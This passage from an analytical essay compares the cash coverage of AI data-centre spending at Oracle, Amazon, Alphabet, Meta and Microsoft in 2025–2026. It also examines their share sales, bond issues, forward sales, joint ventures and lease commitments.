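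Finally, the chips have to keep generating revenue for the length of the contract. Oracle said in September that it had renewed or resold capacity on expiring contracts at prices 20% higher, and that most of the chips involved were at least four years old. This is good evidence that older chips can stay useful, but it comes from a small sample during a shortage. About 30,500 chips came up for renewal in the quarter to May, while Oracle delivered 131,000 at Abilene alone in the next quarter. Morningstar's *After Earnings, Is Oracle Stock a Buy, a Sell, or Fairly Valued?* bases its valuation on AI demand staying healthy relative to supply and on Oracle's data centers running at full capacity.

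As long as the customer pays, a fall in the market price of computing doesn't hurt Oracle until the contract ends. If the customer stops paying, Oracle has to rent out the chips at whatever price it can get. An AI company is most likely to default when demand for AI is weak, which is also when other customers would pay the least to rent the chips.

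## How much of the building each company's own cash pays for

Even when a signed contract justifies a data center, the builder needs cash before the customer pays. Hoffman argued that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft could take that cash from their own businesses and Oracle couldn't. This was true of the last full year each company completed before the February raise, though Amazon barely covered its capex and Oracle fell just short. By the autumn of 2026, Microsoft was the only one of the four hyperscalers still bringing in more cash than it spent on building.

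Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Company | Period | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Cash coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Year to May 2025 | 20.8 | 21.2 | −0.4 | 98% |
| Oracle | Year to May 2026 | 32.0 | 55.7 | −23.7 | 57% |
| Oracle | June to August 2026 | 23.1 | 28.5 | −5.4 | 81% |
| Amazon | 2025 | 139.5 | 128.3 | 11.2 | 109% |
| Amazon | Year to September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 | 80% |
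| Alphabet | 2025 | 164.7 | 91.4 | 73.3 | 180% |
| Alphabet | Year to September 2026 | 179.5 | 159.8 | 19.7 | 112% |
| Alphabet | July to September 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | 82% |
| Meta | 2025 | 115.8 | 72.2 | 43.6 | 160% |
| Meta | July to September 2026 | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | 94% |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2025 | 136.2 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 211% |
| Microsoft | July to September 2026 | — | 45.2, with leases | Positive | Over 100% |

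Amazon's capex in the table is its reported operating cash flow minus its reported free cash flow. Microsoft's $45.2 billion includes leased equipment, so it is not directly comparable with the $64.6 billion the company paid in cash in the earlier year.

### Oracle's fall to 57% and its apparent recovery

In fiscal 2025, Oracle's operating cash flow fell $0.4 billion short of its capex. Over the following year, operating cash flow rose 54% but capex rose 163%, so cash flow covered a smaller share of the spending. If capex had stayed at its 2025 level, operating cash flow would have covered it one and a half times.

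The apparent recovery to 81% in June to August 2026 is a poor guide to what Oracle's business earns. Oracle's operating cash flow in those three months was higher than its revenue of $19.3 billion. That can't normally happen, because operating cash flow is what's left after paying staff and suppliers. But Oracle's includes customers' prepayments for chips, so it can be well above revenue for a while.

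Oracle's operating cash flow rose 184% from about $8.1 billion a year earlier, while revenue rose 30%. If operating cash flow had grown only as fast as revenue, it would have been about $10.6 billion, or 37% of capex.

Over the year to August 2026, a steadier measure than a single quarter, Oracle's operating cash flow was about $47 billion and its capex about $76 billion. Operating cash flow therefore covered about 62% of capex, even with the prepayments. These totals replace the June to August 2025 quarter, when capex was $8.5 billion, with the latest quarter.

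### What earns each company's cash

Oracle's traditional source of cash is the annual fee that customers pay for updates and support for its databases and other software. Many of these customers would find it expensive and risky to switch to a competitor. The fees make up most of what Oracle calls software revenue, which fell 1% to $24.5 billion in fiscal 2026. Revenue from cloud applications, the business programs that Oracle rents out by subscription, grew 11% to $15.9 billion.

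Even if both businesses had cost nothing to run, their combined revenue of $40.4 billion would have covered only 73% of Oracle's capex. Software revenue then fell another 3% in the quarter to August 2026. Most of Oracle's growth comes from cloud infrastructure, the business that needs the capex.

Amazon is less different from Oracle in this respect than Hoffman's argument implies, because most of its operating income comes from an older and larger version of the cloud business Oracle is trying to build. Operating income is profit before interest and tax, which isn't the same as cash, but it shows where the money comes from. Amazon Web Services (AWS) earned $45.6 billion of Amazon's $80.0 billion operating income in 2025, or 57%. That share rose to 63% in July to September 2026, when AWS earned $17.8 billion and retail and Amazon's other businesses earned $10.3 billion (Amazon, 2026).

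Amazon's capex now also exceeds its operating cash flow. Its free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025, and Amazon (2026) reported $1.2 billion for the year to March 2026. For the year to September, free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion, because operating cash flow rose 29% while capex rose 82%. In July, Amazon raised its 2026 capex plan from $200 billion to $220 billion (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

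Alphabet makes most of its money from advertising. Google Search and related services brought in $63.35 billion of its $127.58 billion revenue in July to September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Cloud is now a substantial second source, and its operating income tripled in a year to $11.1 billion. But capex roughly doubled over the same period. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that capex exceeded the operating income of Google Services, the division that includes Search and YouTube, by about $12.2 billion.

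Some of Alphabet's shortfall may be temporary. Its operating cash flow fell 13% from a year earlier even though its operating income rose 30%. The main reason was working capital, the cash tied up in items such as unsold goods and unpaid customer bills. Changes in working capital used $17.4 billion in the quarter, after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier. Without those changes, operating cash flow would have been $59.7 billion, or 116% of capex.

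That adjustment is generous, because Alphabet did spend the money, and a growing business usually has to keep adding to its working capital. With the same adjustment, coverage was 186% a year earlier. Free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row. Working capital accounts for this quarter's negative figure, but faster building explains most of the decline over the year.

Meta depends almost entirely on advertising, which brought in $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion revenue in July to September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Its operating cash flow was $32.8 billion, according to 杨's Chinese-language report *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (2026). That was about 9% more than a year earlier, while capex rose about 80%.

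Meta's small deficit is partly a choice. Reality Labs, its virtual- and augmented-reality division, had an operating loss of $4.1 billion in the quarter, nearly twice Meta's negative free cash flow. If most of that loss was in cash, Meta could have covered its capex by closing the division. Meta expects the division to lose $18 to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027. A $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement also cut Meta's profit in the quarter, but it may not have contributed to the deficit, because a charge reduces operating cash flow only when the company pays it.

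Microsoft sells software subscriptions, mainly to businesses, and runs Azure, its largest cloud service. Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) reports that Azure's revenue rose 48% to $33.2 billion in the July to September quarter of 2026, while revenue from Microsoft 365 subscriptions rose 17% for both businesses and consumers. Those gains easily outweighed a 3% fall in sales in its devices and consumer division.

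Microsoft's capex, including leases, rose 30% to $45.2 billion, below the $50.7 billion analysts expected. 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) contrasted Microsoft's positive free cash flow with that of other hyperscalers. The Irish Times' *Microsoft’s cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026) described a "widening financial divide" among the biggest AI spenders. Microsoft's capex is still growing faster than its operating income, which rose 21% to $45.9 billion, but by a much smaller margin than at the other companies.

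### Leases and other differences in the accounts

Companies can get the same equipment in ways that have very different effects on free cash flow. Suppose a company needs $1 billion of servers:

- If it buys them, capex rises by $1 billion and free cash flow falls by the same amount.
- If it uses a finance lease, which works much like buying with a loan, it pays little at the start. Its later repayments of principal count as financing, so they don't reduce free cash flow as most companies define it. Only the interest does.
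- If it uses an operating lease, which works like ordinary rent, its payments reduce operating cash flow over the years it uses the servers. They never count as capex.

Companies also differ in what they count as capex. Meta includes principal repayments on finance leases, which makes its coverage slightly lower than under the usual definition. Microsoft's headline capex includes the full value of assets it gets through finance leases, before it has paid for them. In fiscal 2025, that figure was about $88 billion, compared with $64.6 billion in cash purchases. Using the headline figure reduces Microsoft's coverage from 211% to 154%, below Alphabet's 180% and Meta's 160%.

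A shift away from leasing can reduce a company's free cash flow even if it builds no more than before. Microsoft's total capex grew 30% in July to September 2026. The company said its cash purchases grew faster than that, partly because it used fewer finance leases and partly because it received some equipment in one quarter and paid for it in another.

Leasing makes Oracle's coverage look better because most of the cost of its buildings is rent, which isn't counted in capex. The hyperscalers lease some buildings too, but they build many of their own. Alphabet planned to spend about 60% of its 2026 capex on servers and 40% on data centers and networking equipment, according to S&P Global (2026). If Alphabet rented all its buildings, its capex would be much lower, and it would pay the difference gradually as rent.

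About 75% of Microsoft's capex in the latest quarter went to short-lived assets such as processors, up from 50% a year earlier. A company can use a data center for decades but has to replace its chips much sooner, so capex on chips is harder to treat as a one-time expense that will disappear when a building boom ends.

When an Oracle customer supplies its own chips, Oracle runs a larger data center without buying the equipment, so those chips never appear in its capex. Alphabet now sells complete systems built around its own AI chips, and building up stock for sale reduces its operating cash flow but isn't part of capex. It put $11.0 billion into inventory in the first nine months of 2026, though it didn't say how much of that was for chip systems. When Alphabet runs short of computing capacity, it rents more from other companies, which also reduces its operating cash flow.

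Amazon subtracts proceeds from asset sales and incentives from its capex, so its coverage looks slightly better than it would if it counted purchases alone. Its capex also includes spending that has little to do with renting out computing power, as D'Innocenzio reported that the $220 billion plan covers robots and satellites as well as AI data centers. Amazon has to fund that spending too, but including it makes coverage a less precise measure of whether the company can pay for AI.

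Operating cash flow doesn't deduct wages that companies pay in shares, which is a weakness of the measure. Alphabet's stock-based pay was $8.6 billion in July to September 2026, a fifth of its operating cash flow. Paying in shares saved Alphabet that cash but diluted existing shareholders. A company that pays its engineers more in shares and less in cash has higher coverage for the same work.

Coverage also leaves out dividends and share buybacks. Deducting Oracle's dividends reduces its fiscal 2026 coverage from 57% to 47%. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results show that it spent $10.2 billion on dividends and buybacks in July to September 2026. Buybacks are easier to stop than dividends, and Alphabet, which had been buying back shares a year earlier, bought none that quarter. A company that is still making large buybacks therefore has cash it could redirect to building, which its coverage doesn't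 show.

These differences make small gaps in the table unreliable. One quarter with Oracle at 81% and Amazon at 80% doesn't show that Oracle was in a better position. But most of the adjustments that matter to Oracle, including those for rented buildings, prepayments and customers' own chips, would make its position look worse. The differences narrow Microsoft's lead over the other hyperscalers, but they don't bring any of the four close to Oracle's 57%.

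### Forecasts of the hyperscalers' cash

Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research, a London firm that analyzes technology companies for investors, expected the four hyperscalers to spend $1.8 trillion on capex through 2028, about $600 billion more than their underlying businesses would generate (Saxena, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, 21 September 2026). He expected capex to take nearly all their operating cash flow in 2026. His figures imply that the companies' combined cash would cover about 67% of their combined capex over the whole period, with most of the shortfall after 2026.

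The $1.8 trillion total is hard to interpret without knowing when the forecast period begins. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, put the four companies' expected capex at more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. If they spent the same amount in 2027 and 2028, the three-year total would be almost $2.2 trillion. A total of $1.8 trillion for all three years would require spending to fall sharply after 2026, but Alphabet has said its capex will rise in 2027. The forecast makes more sense if it mainly covers 2027 and 2028. If it covers all three years, the shortfall could be much larger than $600 billion unless the companies also bring in more cash than Fontanelli expected.

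"Underlying businesses" is also ambiguous. If the term excludes revenue from new AI services, those services and outside investors must together provide the $600 billion. If it includes that revenue, the full amount must come from investors or savings.

The 2026 part of the forecast may have been too optimistic, judging by results that came out a month later. If Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each bring in the same operating cash flow in calendar 2026 as in the year to September, they will have about $481 billion together, about $79 billion less than the roughly $560 billion they plan to spend on capex. The capex total uses the midpoints of the ranges for Alphabet ($195 to $205 billion) and Meta ($135 to $145 billion).

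The four companies' combined cash would cover their combined capex only if Microsoft had a surplus at least as large as the other three's shortfall, or if the other three had a much stronger fourth quarter than last year's. Microsoft's free cash flow was $71.6 billion in fiscal 2025, before much of the recent rise in its spending. Either way, a combined figure offsets Amazon's deficit with Microsoft's surplus, even though Microsoft's cash doesn't pay for Amazon's data centers.

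Alphabet's operating cash flow will probably cover less of its capital spending in the last quarter of 2026 than in the quarter before. To reach its planned range for the year, Alphabet has to spend another $63 to $73 billion. Its operating cash flow in the last quarter of 2025 was about $52 billion. The same amount this time would cover between 72% and 83% of the spending, and operating cash flow would have to rise by at least a fifth to cover even the low end.

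If Amazon stopped increasing its capex, its operating cash flow could catch up fairly quickly. Another 29% rise would bring operating cash flow to about $217 billion, or 99% of a $220 billion capex budget. But Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects AWS sales to grow by 40% in each of the next two years. That would be hard to do without building more, so capex may continue to exceed operating cash flow.

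### Whether the contrast held

Oracle's operating cash flow covered 98% of its capex in fiscal 2025, but those figures were eight months old when Hoffman wrote and made its position look much better than it was. In the year to November 2025, the latest it had reported, operating cash flow of $22.3 billion covered about 63% of its $35.5 billion capex. The four hyperscalers together had covered 156% of theirs in their last full years, so the contrast with Oracle was real.

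Coverage was weakest for Amazon, whose operating cash flow exceeded its capex by only $11.2 billion in 2025. Microsoft's coverage fell to 120% in October to December 2025, far below its figure for fiscal 2025. Its operating cash flow that quarter was $35.8 billion, and it paid $29.9 billion for property and equipment.

Amazon and Alphabet announced their 2026 plans later in the week of Hoffman's column, and those plans would have made her argument harder to make. Amazon needed its operating cash flow to grow 43% in one year to cover its planned capex. Alphabet needed 12% growth to cover the top of its range, and Meta, which had announced its plan in January, needed 17%. Oracle needed 140% to cover its $50 billion capex forecast for fiscal 2026.

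Amazon missed that mark, with growth of 29% in the year to September. Alphabet's operating cash flow grew 13% in the first nine months of 2026 and Meta's grew about 22%, both enough to pay for the plans they had announced at the start of the year if the growth continued. Alphabet's cash flow fell behind because the company raised its spending plan. Meta also raised its budget, but its cash flow roughly kept up. Oracle's operating cash flow was $32.0 billion in fiscal 2026, which would have left it $18 billion short even if it had kept to the $50 billion of spending it forecast in February.

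Hoffman's description therefore no longer fits all four hyperscalers. It still fits Microsoft. Meta is close to balance, and Alphabet's operating cash flow covered its capex over the year to September but not in the latest quarter. Amazon needed $42.4 billion beyond its operating cash flow, more than Oracle did in any period in the table.

Relative to the size of its business, Oracle still has by far the largest gap. Over the latest twelve months, Amazon would have had to spend 20% less on building to stay within its operating cash flow, and Oracle 38% less. Oracle's capex in its latest quarter was 148% of its revenue, so that quarter's sales couldn't have covered it even if the company had no running costs. The same ratio was 54% at Meta, 49% at Microsoft and 40% at Alphabet. Those three could cover their building by turning about half their revenue or less into cash, as Meta already does.

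## Where each company finds the rest of the money

Hoffman and Oracle's defenders disagreed about whether Oracle was wise to depend on investors, but both mostly discussed that dependence as Oracle's own problem. A third view is that Oracle needed outside money earlier than its rivals but differs from them only in degree. On this view, AI data centers now cost more than even the largest businesses can pay for, so every company building them will eventually need outside money. Almazora (2026), in *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow*, took Meta's share sale as a sign that "even big tech's biggest cash generators are under pressure" to find funding.

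Oracle sold shares before Alphabet and Meta did, but it was not early in borrowing. Meta had sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 and Amazon $15 billion in November, both before Oracle's plan. Alphabet raised equity in June 2026 and Meta in October, and both used the same combination as Oracle: common stock, mandatory convertible preferred stock and an at-the-market program.

### Alphabet's share sale and its bonds

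On 1 June, Alphabet (2026) proposed to raise $80 billion from shareholders. In its pricing statement a day later, Alphabet (2026) increased the total to $84.75 billion, in four parts:

- $18 billion of common stock in a public sale.
- $16.75 billion of mandatory convertible preferred stock, which pays 6.25% a year and converts in May 2029.
- $10 billion of stock in a private sale to Berkshire Hathaway, the conglomerate that Warren Buffett built.
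- Up to $40 billion of stock through an at-the-market program, which Alphabet didn't expect to start using until the third quarter.

The banks then used their options to buy more, which took the total to $90 billion, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026). Even the original $80 billion would have beaten the previous record for a share sale, the $70 billion that the Brazilian oil company Petrobras raised in 2010, according to PYMNTS's *Alphabet Increases Record-Breaking Stock Offering to Feed AI Demand* (2026).

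Almazora and Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, both described the whole $84.75 billion as money Alphabet raised in June. Nearly half of it was to come from the at-the-market program, which had not begun. The sales that closed or were due to close that week came to about $50 billion: $20.7 billion of common stock, $19.3 billion of preferred stock and Berkshire's $10 billion. From July to September, Alphabet sold another $12.4 billion of shares, presumably through the program, since the other sales were over. By the end of September, it had therefore received about $62 billion and could still sell up to $27.6 billion more.

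Berkshire paid about 1% less per share than the public did. It could easily afford the purchase because its insurance and other businesses held $359.2 billion in cash and US Treasury bills at the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Says $10 Billion Share Placement to Berkshire Affiliate Will Support AI* (2026).

Alphabet's preferred stock is similar to Oracle's. Both convert about three years after the sale, and in both the holder gives up the first 25% of any rise in the share price. Alphabet pays a 6.25% dividend and Oracle pays 6.5%. The dividend on this kind of stock also depends on interest rates at the time and on how much investors expect the common stock to move, so the small gap doesn't mean investors thought the two companies almost equally safe.

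Alphabet also spent part of the proceeds on capped calls, options that pay out if its shares rise well above the June price, up to about $530. The payout offsets some of the dilution when the preferred stock converts. A company desperate for cash would have less reason to spend it this way.

The at-the-market program is harder to interpret because Alphabet expected about $30 billion of the proceeds to offset taxes on employees' share awards in 2026. Suppose an employee receives shares worth $1,000 and owes $400 in tax. Alphabet hands over $600 worth of shares, keeps the other $400 worth and pays the tax in cash. In effect, it buys back $400 of its own stock. Under the new approach, it also sells $400 of new shares on the market. This restores its cash, but investors and the employee together hold $1,000 of new shares instead of $600.

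Although that money isn't designated for data centers, it covers taxes that Alphabet would otherwise have paid with cash it can now spend on chips. Companies record these tax payments as financing, so free cash flow excludes them. Alphabet's free cash flow was $19.7 billion in the year to September, less than the roughly $30 billion it expected to pay in these taxes, even before dividends. Alphabet therefore needed more outside money than its free cash flow suggests.

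Alphabet also borrowed heavily. It said in June that it had raised more than $85 billion of debt in six currencies over the previous year and owed more than $100 billion in total. It then sold $28.7 billion of notes from July to September, Rijo reported. The notes and new shares together raised $41.1 billion that quarter, when operating cash flow fell $9.1 billion short of capex.

Luke Lango, an independent technology analyst, exaggerated when he wrote, in a note that Gerut quoted, that Alphabet was now funding its AI construction "with shareholders' money instead of its own cash". Alphabet's own cash still covered 82% of its capex in the quarter he was discussing. He was more accurate when he said the problem was how to pay for the construction rather than a lack of demand. Oracle's defenders had said much the same about Oracle in February.

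### Meta's shares and how a forward sale works

On 26 October 2026, Meta launched two offerings worth a total of $35 billion: $12.5 billion of mandatory convertible preferred stock and $22.5 billion of common stock. The banks had an option to buy 15% more of the preferred stock, and Meta increased the common stock offering to $25 billion when it set the price later that day. It also described a possible third sale of up to $60 billion, which is why many reports put the plan at $95 billion.

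Meta isn't selling the common stock in the usual way. It is using forward sale agreements, in which a company fixes the price now but issues the shares and collects the money later. EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026) described the arrangement, which works as follows:

1. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, acting as forward purchasers, supply 40 million existing Meta shares, which they can borrow from other holders.
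2. Underwriters sell those shares to investors at $625 each. Meta receives nothing at this stage.
3. On one or more dates up to 19 November 2027, Meta issues 40 million new shares to the forward purchasers and receives about $24.9 billion.
4. The forward purchasers use the new shares to return the ones they borrowed.

Meta's $24.9 billion works out to about $622.50 a share for 40 million shares. Forward agreements usually adjust the price for interest and dividends, but Meta knows roughly what it will receive whether its stock rises or falls. If the stock is at $500 at settlement, selling the shares on the market would raise only $20 billion, so the agreement leaves Meta $4.9 billion better off. If the stock is at $750, Meta gives up $5.1 billion.

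Existing shareholders aren't diluted until Meta issues the new shares, and Meta doesn't have to hold $25 billion before it needs it. A company that had to pay builders next month could use this method only if it had other money. Meta had $82.45 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of September, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches US$35B stock offering to fund AI expansion* (2026).

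Almazora reported that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom had expressed interest in buying up to $5 billion of the common stock between them. All three sell chips to Meta, so if they buy, some of the outside money will come from companies that expect to get it back as sales. The amount is small compared with Meta's budget, but the arrangement would resemble the one between Oracle, OpenAI and Nvidia that worried investors in February, in which suppliers and customers depend on the same money.

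The $60 billion program is still only a plan. Meta would sell new Class C shares, which it doesn't expect to begin trading until the first quarter of 2027. It hadn't agreed terms with any bank when it announced the program, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Launches $35 Billion Stock Offerings, Outlines Up to $60 Billion More* (2026). Because the shares carry no votes, Meta could sell a great deal of stock without weakening the control of its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

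Meta's long-term debt was $80.92 billion in September, almost as much as its cash and securities. It had sold another set of bonds that spring, in six parts, and the part due in 2066 pays 6.45%, according to a Meta filing reproduced by financialreports.eu. Oracle's forty-year bonds from February pay 6.85%, which is 0.4 percentage points more, or $4 million a year on each $1 billion. The comparison is approximate because the two companies borrowed almost three months apart and market rates may have changed in between.

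### Letting a joint venture borrow

Meta has also moved some of its construction into a joint venture, a separate company that it co-owns with investors. In October 2025, it set up the venture with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital for its Louisiana data center, whose financing had worried Shalett. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. The partners expected to spend about $27 billion on the buildings and on long-lived power, cooling and network equipment.

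Suppose a building costs $10 billion. If Meta builds it alone, it spends $10 billion in capex before the building opens. If a venture with the same ownership builds it, Meta puts in $2 billion and outside investors put in $8 billion, much of which the venture may borrow. Meta then rents the building. Rent of $1 billion a year would lower Meta's operating cash flow by that amount, but Meta would have spent $8 billion less during construction.

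Accounting rules let Meta leave the venture's debt off its balance sheet as long as it doesn't control the venture. In Louisiana, Meta received about $3 billion at the start because it had already begun building and the investors paid for part of that work.

Meta still carries much of the risk. Its first lease in Louisiana lasts only four years, with options to extend, and few lenders would finance a building that expensive on a promise of four years' rent. Meta therefore guaranteed part of the site's value for the first 16 years of operation. If it leaves and the site is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta must make up the difference, up to a limit. Meta is most likely to leave when it needs less computing power, and other tenants may not want the site at that point either.

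Oracle gets a similar effect without owning a share of the buildings, because developers borrow to build the data centers it leases. Investors have begun financing chips this way too. On the day Meta launched its share sale, SpaceX disclosed that an affiliate of Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, would buy AI chips and servers and lease them to SpaceX. Almazora put the principal payments in that deal at about $40 billion.

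Meta told investors it would use operating cash flow, investment-grade debt, partnerships and equity. The totals for its share and bond sales leave out the partnerships, so they understate how much outsiders are paying for.

### Amazon's borrowing and Microsoft's leases

Amazon's free cash flow was still positive in November 2025, when it raised $15 billion in its first US dollar bond sale in about three years. Its shortfall in the year to September 2026 was $42.4 billion, nearly three times that amount, and it had to borrow or use savings to cover it. Amazon pays no dividend, so it can't free up cash by cutting one.

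That means Amazon doesn't fit well with either Hoffman's argument or the third view. It has needed more money beyond its operating cash flow than Alphabet or Meta has, but they sold stock and Amazon didn't. Whether a company sells stock is therefore an unreliable sign of how short of cash it is.

Microsoft is the strongest evidence that not all of the richer companies now need outside money. From July to September 2026, it was still paying dividends and buying back shares with its own cash, while Alphabet and Meta were selling shares or preparing to.

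Even Microsoft uses some outside money, because its finance leases are a form of borrowing. In fiscal 2025, its capex was about $23 billion higher with them than without, or 17% of its operating cash flow. Part of that gap may come from the timing of Microsoft's payments rather than from leases. Microsoft could probably have bought all of this equipment outright, since its free cash flow that year was about three times as large as the gap.

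### Money planned and money received

The largest headline figures include shares that Alphabet and Meta may never sell. The table lists separately each company's plan, what it has sold, and what it has been paid before costs.

| Sale | Planned | Sold or priced | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's February plan | $45 to $50 billion | $50 billion | All by August 2026 |
| Alphabet's stock and preferred stock, including Berkshire | $40 billion | $50 billion | June 2026 |
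| Alphabet's at-the-market program | Up to $40 billion | $12.4 billion by September 2026 | $12.4 billion |
| Meta's preferred stock | $12.5 billion | $12.5 billion | On closing, soon after the October sale |
| Meta's forward sale | $22.5 billion | $25 billion | About $24.9 billion by November 2027 |
| Meta's at-the-market program | Up to $60 billion | None | None before 2027 |

Meta announced plans to raise nearly twice as much as Oracle, but only the $12.5 billion of preferred stock was due to bring in cash immediately. If Meta never sells the Class C shares, its plan will raise about $37 billion, less than Oracle's.

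### How large the sums are for each company

Relative to operating cash flow or market value (the price of all of a company's shares), Oracle's $50 billion is a far greater burden than its rivals' totals. Comparing dollar totals alone favors Oracle because its rivals are so much bigger.

Alphabet had raised at least $91 billion of outside money in 2026 by September, counting the $62.4 billion of equity and the notes it sold from July to September. It also sold bonds earlier in the year, and if all of the $85 billion it borrowed in the year to June had fallen in 2026, the total would be about $176 billion. Estimates for Meta range from $48 billion to $118 billion. The low estimate includes the October share sales but only $10 billion of its spring bonds, those that mature in 2056 or 2066. The high estimate wrongly assumes that Meta borrowed all of its long-term debt in 2026.

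| | Oracle | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside money, 2026 | $50 billion | $91 to $176 billion | $48 to $118 billion |
| Share of a year's operating cash flow | 106% to 156% | 51% to 98% | 36% to 89% |
| Share of market value | 11% | 2% to 4% | 3% to 7% |
| Equity sold or priced, as a share of market value | 5.4% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| The same, if each company completes its at-the-market program | 5.4% | 2.0% | 6.1% |

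The lower of Oracle's two cash-flow figures is based on operating cash flow of about $47 billion in the year to August 2026, which was swollen by customers' prepayments. The higher is based on the $32.0 billion from fiscal 2026. Alphabet's and Meta's figures use the year to September. The market values, based on prices around the time of each share sale, are about $460 billion for Oracle at $160 a share, $4.4 trillion for Alphabet and $1.6 trillion for Meta. Oracle's column leaves out the $20 billion it set out to raise in November. Including it would make Oracle's position look worse.

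The lowest estimate for Oracle is above the highest for the other two. Oracle's $50 billion raise was more than the cash its business generated in a year, and about a ninth of its market value. Alphabet would have had to raise about $490 billion to match that share of its own market value.

The third view is stronger on equity alone. If Meta sells all $60 billion of Class C shares, it will have sought more equity relative to its market value than Oracle did in February, and will have diluted its shareholders slightly more, though over a longer period.

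Amazon's shortfall of $42.4 billion was 25% of its operating cash flow. That percentage is about half of Alphabet's lowest figure, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Amazon's counts only the shortfall and Alphabet's counts money raised, which far exceeded its shortfall.

### Whether choosing to raise money differs from having to

Hoffman's own reporting gives some support to the third view. In February, she counted Meta among the companies whose cash-rich businesses let them spend without much complaint from investors. In October, in *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026), she described its "rapacious need for cash", which she thought Meta had revealed by creating the nonvoting shares, and noted that it was issuing new stock for the first time since 2013. Her opening covered Meta's own needs and didn't compare it with Oracle, but she could no longer have drawn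 the contrast between them as sharply as she did in February.

Defenders of her original argument can reply that Meta and Alphabet chose to raise money while they were strong, but Oracle had to. One way to check is to ask what would have happened if investors had refused to fund each company.

Oracle started fiscal 2026 with $11.2 billion in cash and short-term investments, and its free cash flow for the year was minus $23.7 billion. If it had spent evenly through the year and raised no new money, it would have run out in less than six months, even without paying dividends or repaying debt. Meta's free cash flow in July to September 2026 was minus $2.1 billion, and its $82.45 billion in cash and securities could have covered a deficit of that size every quarter for more than nine years. Alphabet could have paid for all its capex in the year to September from operating cash flow, although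 it would have needed savings to cover dividends and employees' taxes.

The reply is correct for that period. How the companies raised money also fits it. Alphabet increased its sale because investors wanted more, while Oracle left out the usual option to enlarge its preferred stock sale. Meta arranged to collect most of its money up to a year later.

However, in Myers and Majluf's theory, companies sell shares only as a last resort, so it is puzzling that strong companies sold stock at all. One explanation is that managers thought the price was good. If so, Alphabet's managers were right. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026) reports that Alphabet's Class A shares closed at $283.82 on 29 October. That was a fifth below what the public had paid in June. Another explanation is that Alphabet and Meta expected to need so much money that they didn't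 want to use up their capacity to borrow. Alphabet said the share sale would help it fund its investments "in a balanced way" and keep a healthy balance sheet. Oracle had given a similar reason for splitting its raise between debt and equity.

The two companies' spending commitments make the second explanation look more likely. Meta had about $825 billion of future commitments in September. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Alphabet had $1.08 trillion, some of it extending past 2031. Each total equals about six years of the company's current operating cash flow. According to Almazora, William Blair analysts told clients they expected investors to "continue to question the financing and potential for future capital raises" at Meta.

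Outside funding may also become a necessity for Alphabet, rather than a choice, as early as 2027. Gerut reported that its capex was expected to rise from about $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027. If its operating cash flow grew by a fifth from its level in the year to September, it would reach about $215 billion, $85 billion short of that spending. Alphabet would then need to raise roughly the full amount of its June plan again in a single year. It could avoid that by building less, but like Oracle, it has to build to deliver what it has sold. In the spring it had more than $460 billion of signed cloud business and expected to recognize about half of it as revenue within two years.

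Meta has more freedom to slow down because it builds largely for its own products, but that also makes its spending more speculative. Oracle has customers who have agreed to pay for the capacity it is building, whereas Meta's case rests largely on Muse, a consumer AI agent launched in September. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada opened accounts within about six weeks, but Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said its AI businesses should start adding revenue only in 2027. An investor could reasonably think Oracle had a stronger reason to raise money, even though Meta would be more likely to cope if funding stopped.

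The third view is therefore right that most of Oracle's rivals now need outside money too. But Oracle depends on it so much more that losing it would have different consequences. If investors stopped funding AI, Meta could cut its construction budget and rely on advertising revenue, and Alphabet could go back to funding much of its construction from its own cash flow. Oracle would have to keep paying for data centers its customers had already ordered, or break its contracts with them.

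## What Oracle owes in rent and what its customers owe Oracle

Oracle rents most of its data centers. By 31 August 2026, it had promised $288 billion in rent on leases that had not yet begun, and its customers had promised it $664 billion in future revenue. Oracle's balance sheet leaves out all of that rent and nearly all of that revenue. Oracle plans to pay the rent out of the revenue, but it owes the rent even if a customer stops paying.

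### Rent on buildings that have not opened

Under US accounting rules, a tenant records a lease when the landlord makes the building available, which can be years after signing. Until then, the tenant only has to describe the commitment in a note to its accounts.

Suppose Oracle signs a 17-year lease at $1 billion a year on a data center that will open in two years. The lease doesn't appear on Oracle's balance sheet until the data center opens. Oracle then records a liability of about $10.5 billion, assuming a 6% interest rate, and an asset of similar size for the right to use the building. The liability is less than the $17 billion Oracle will pay in total because money due years from now is worth less than money due today.

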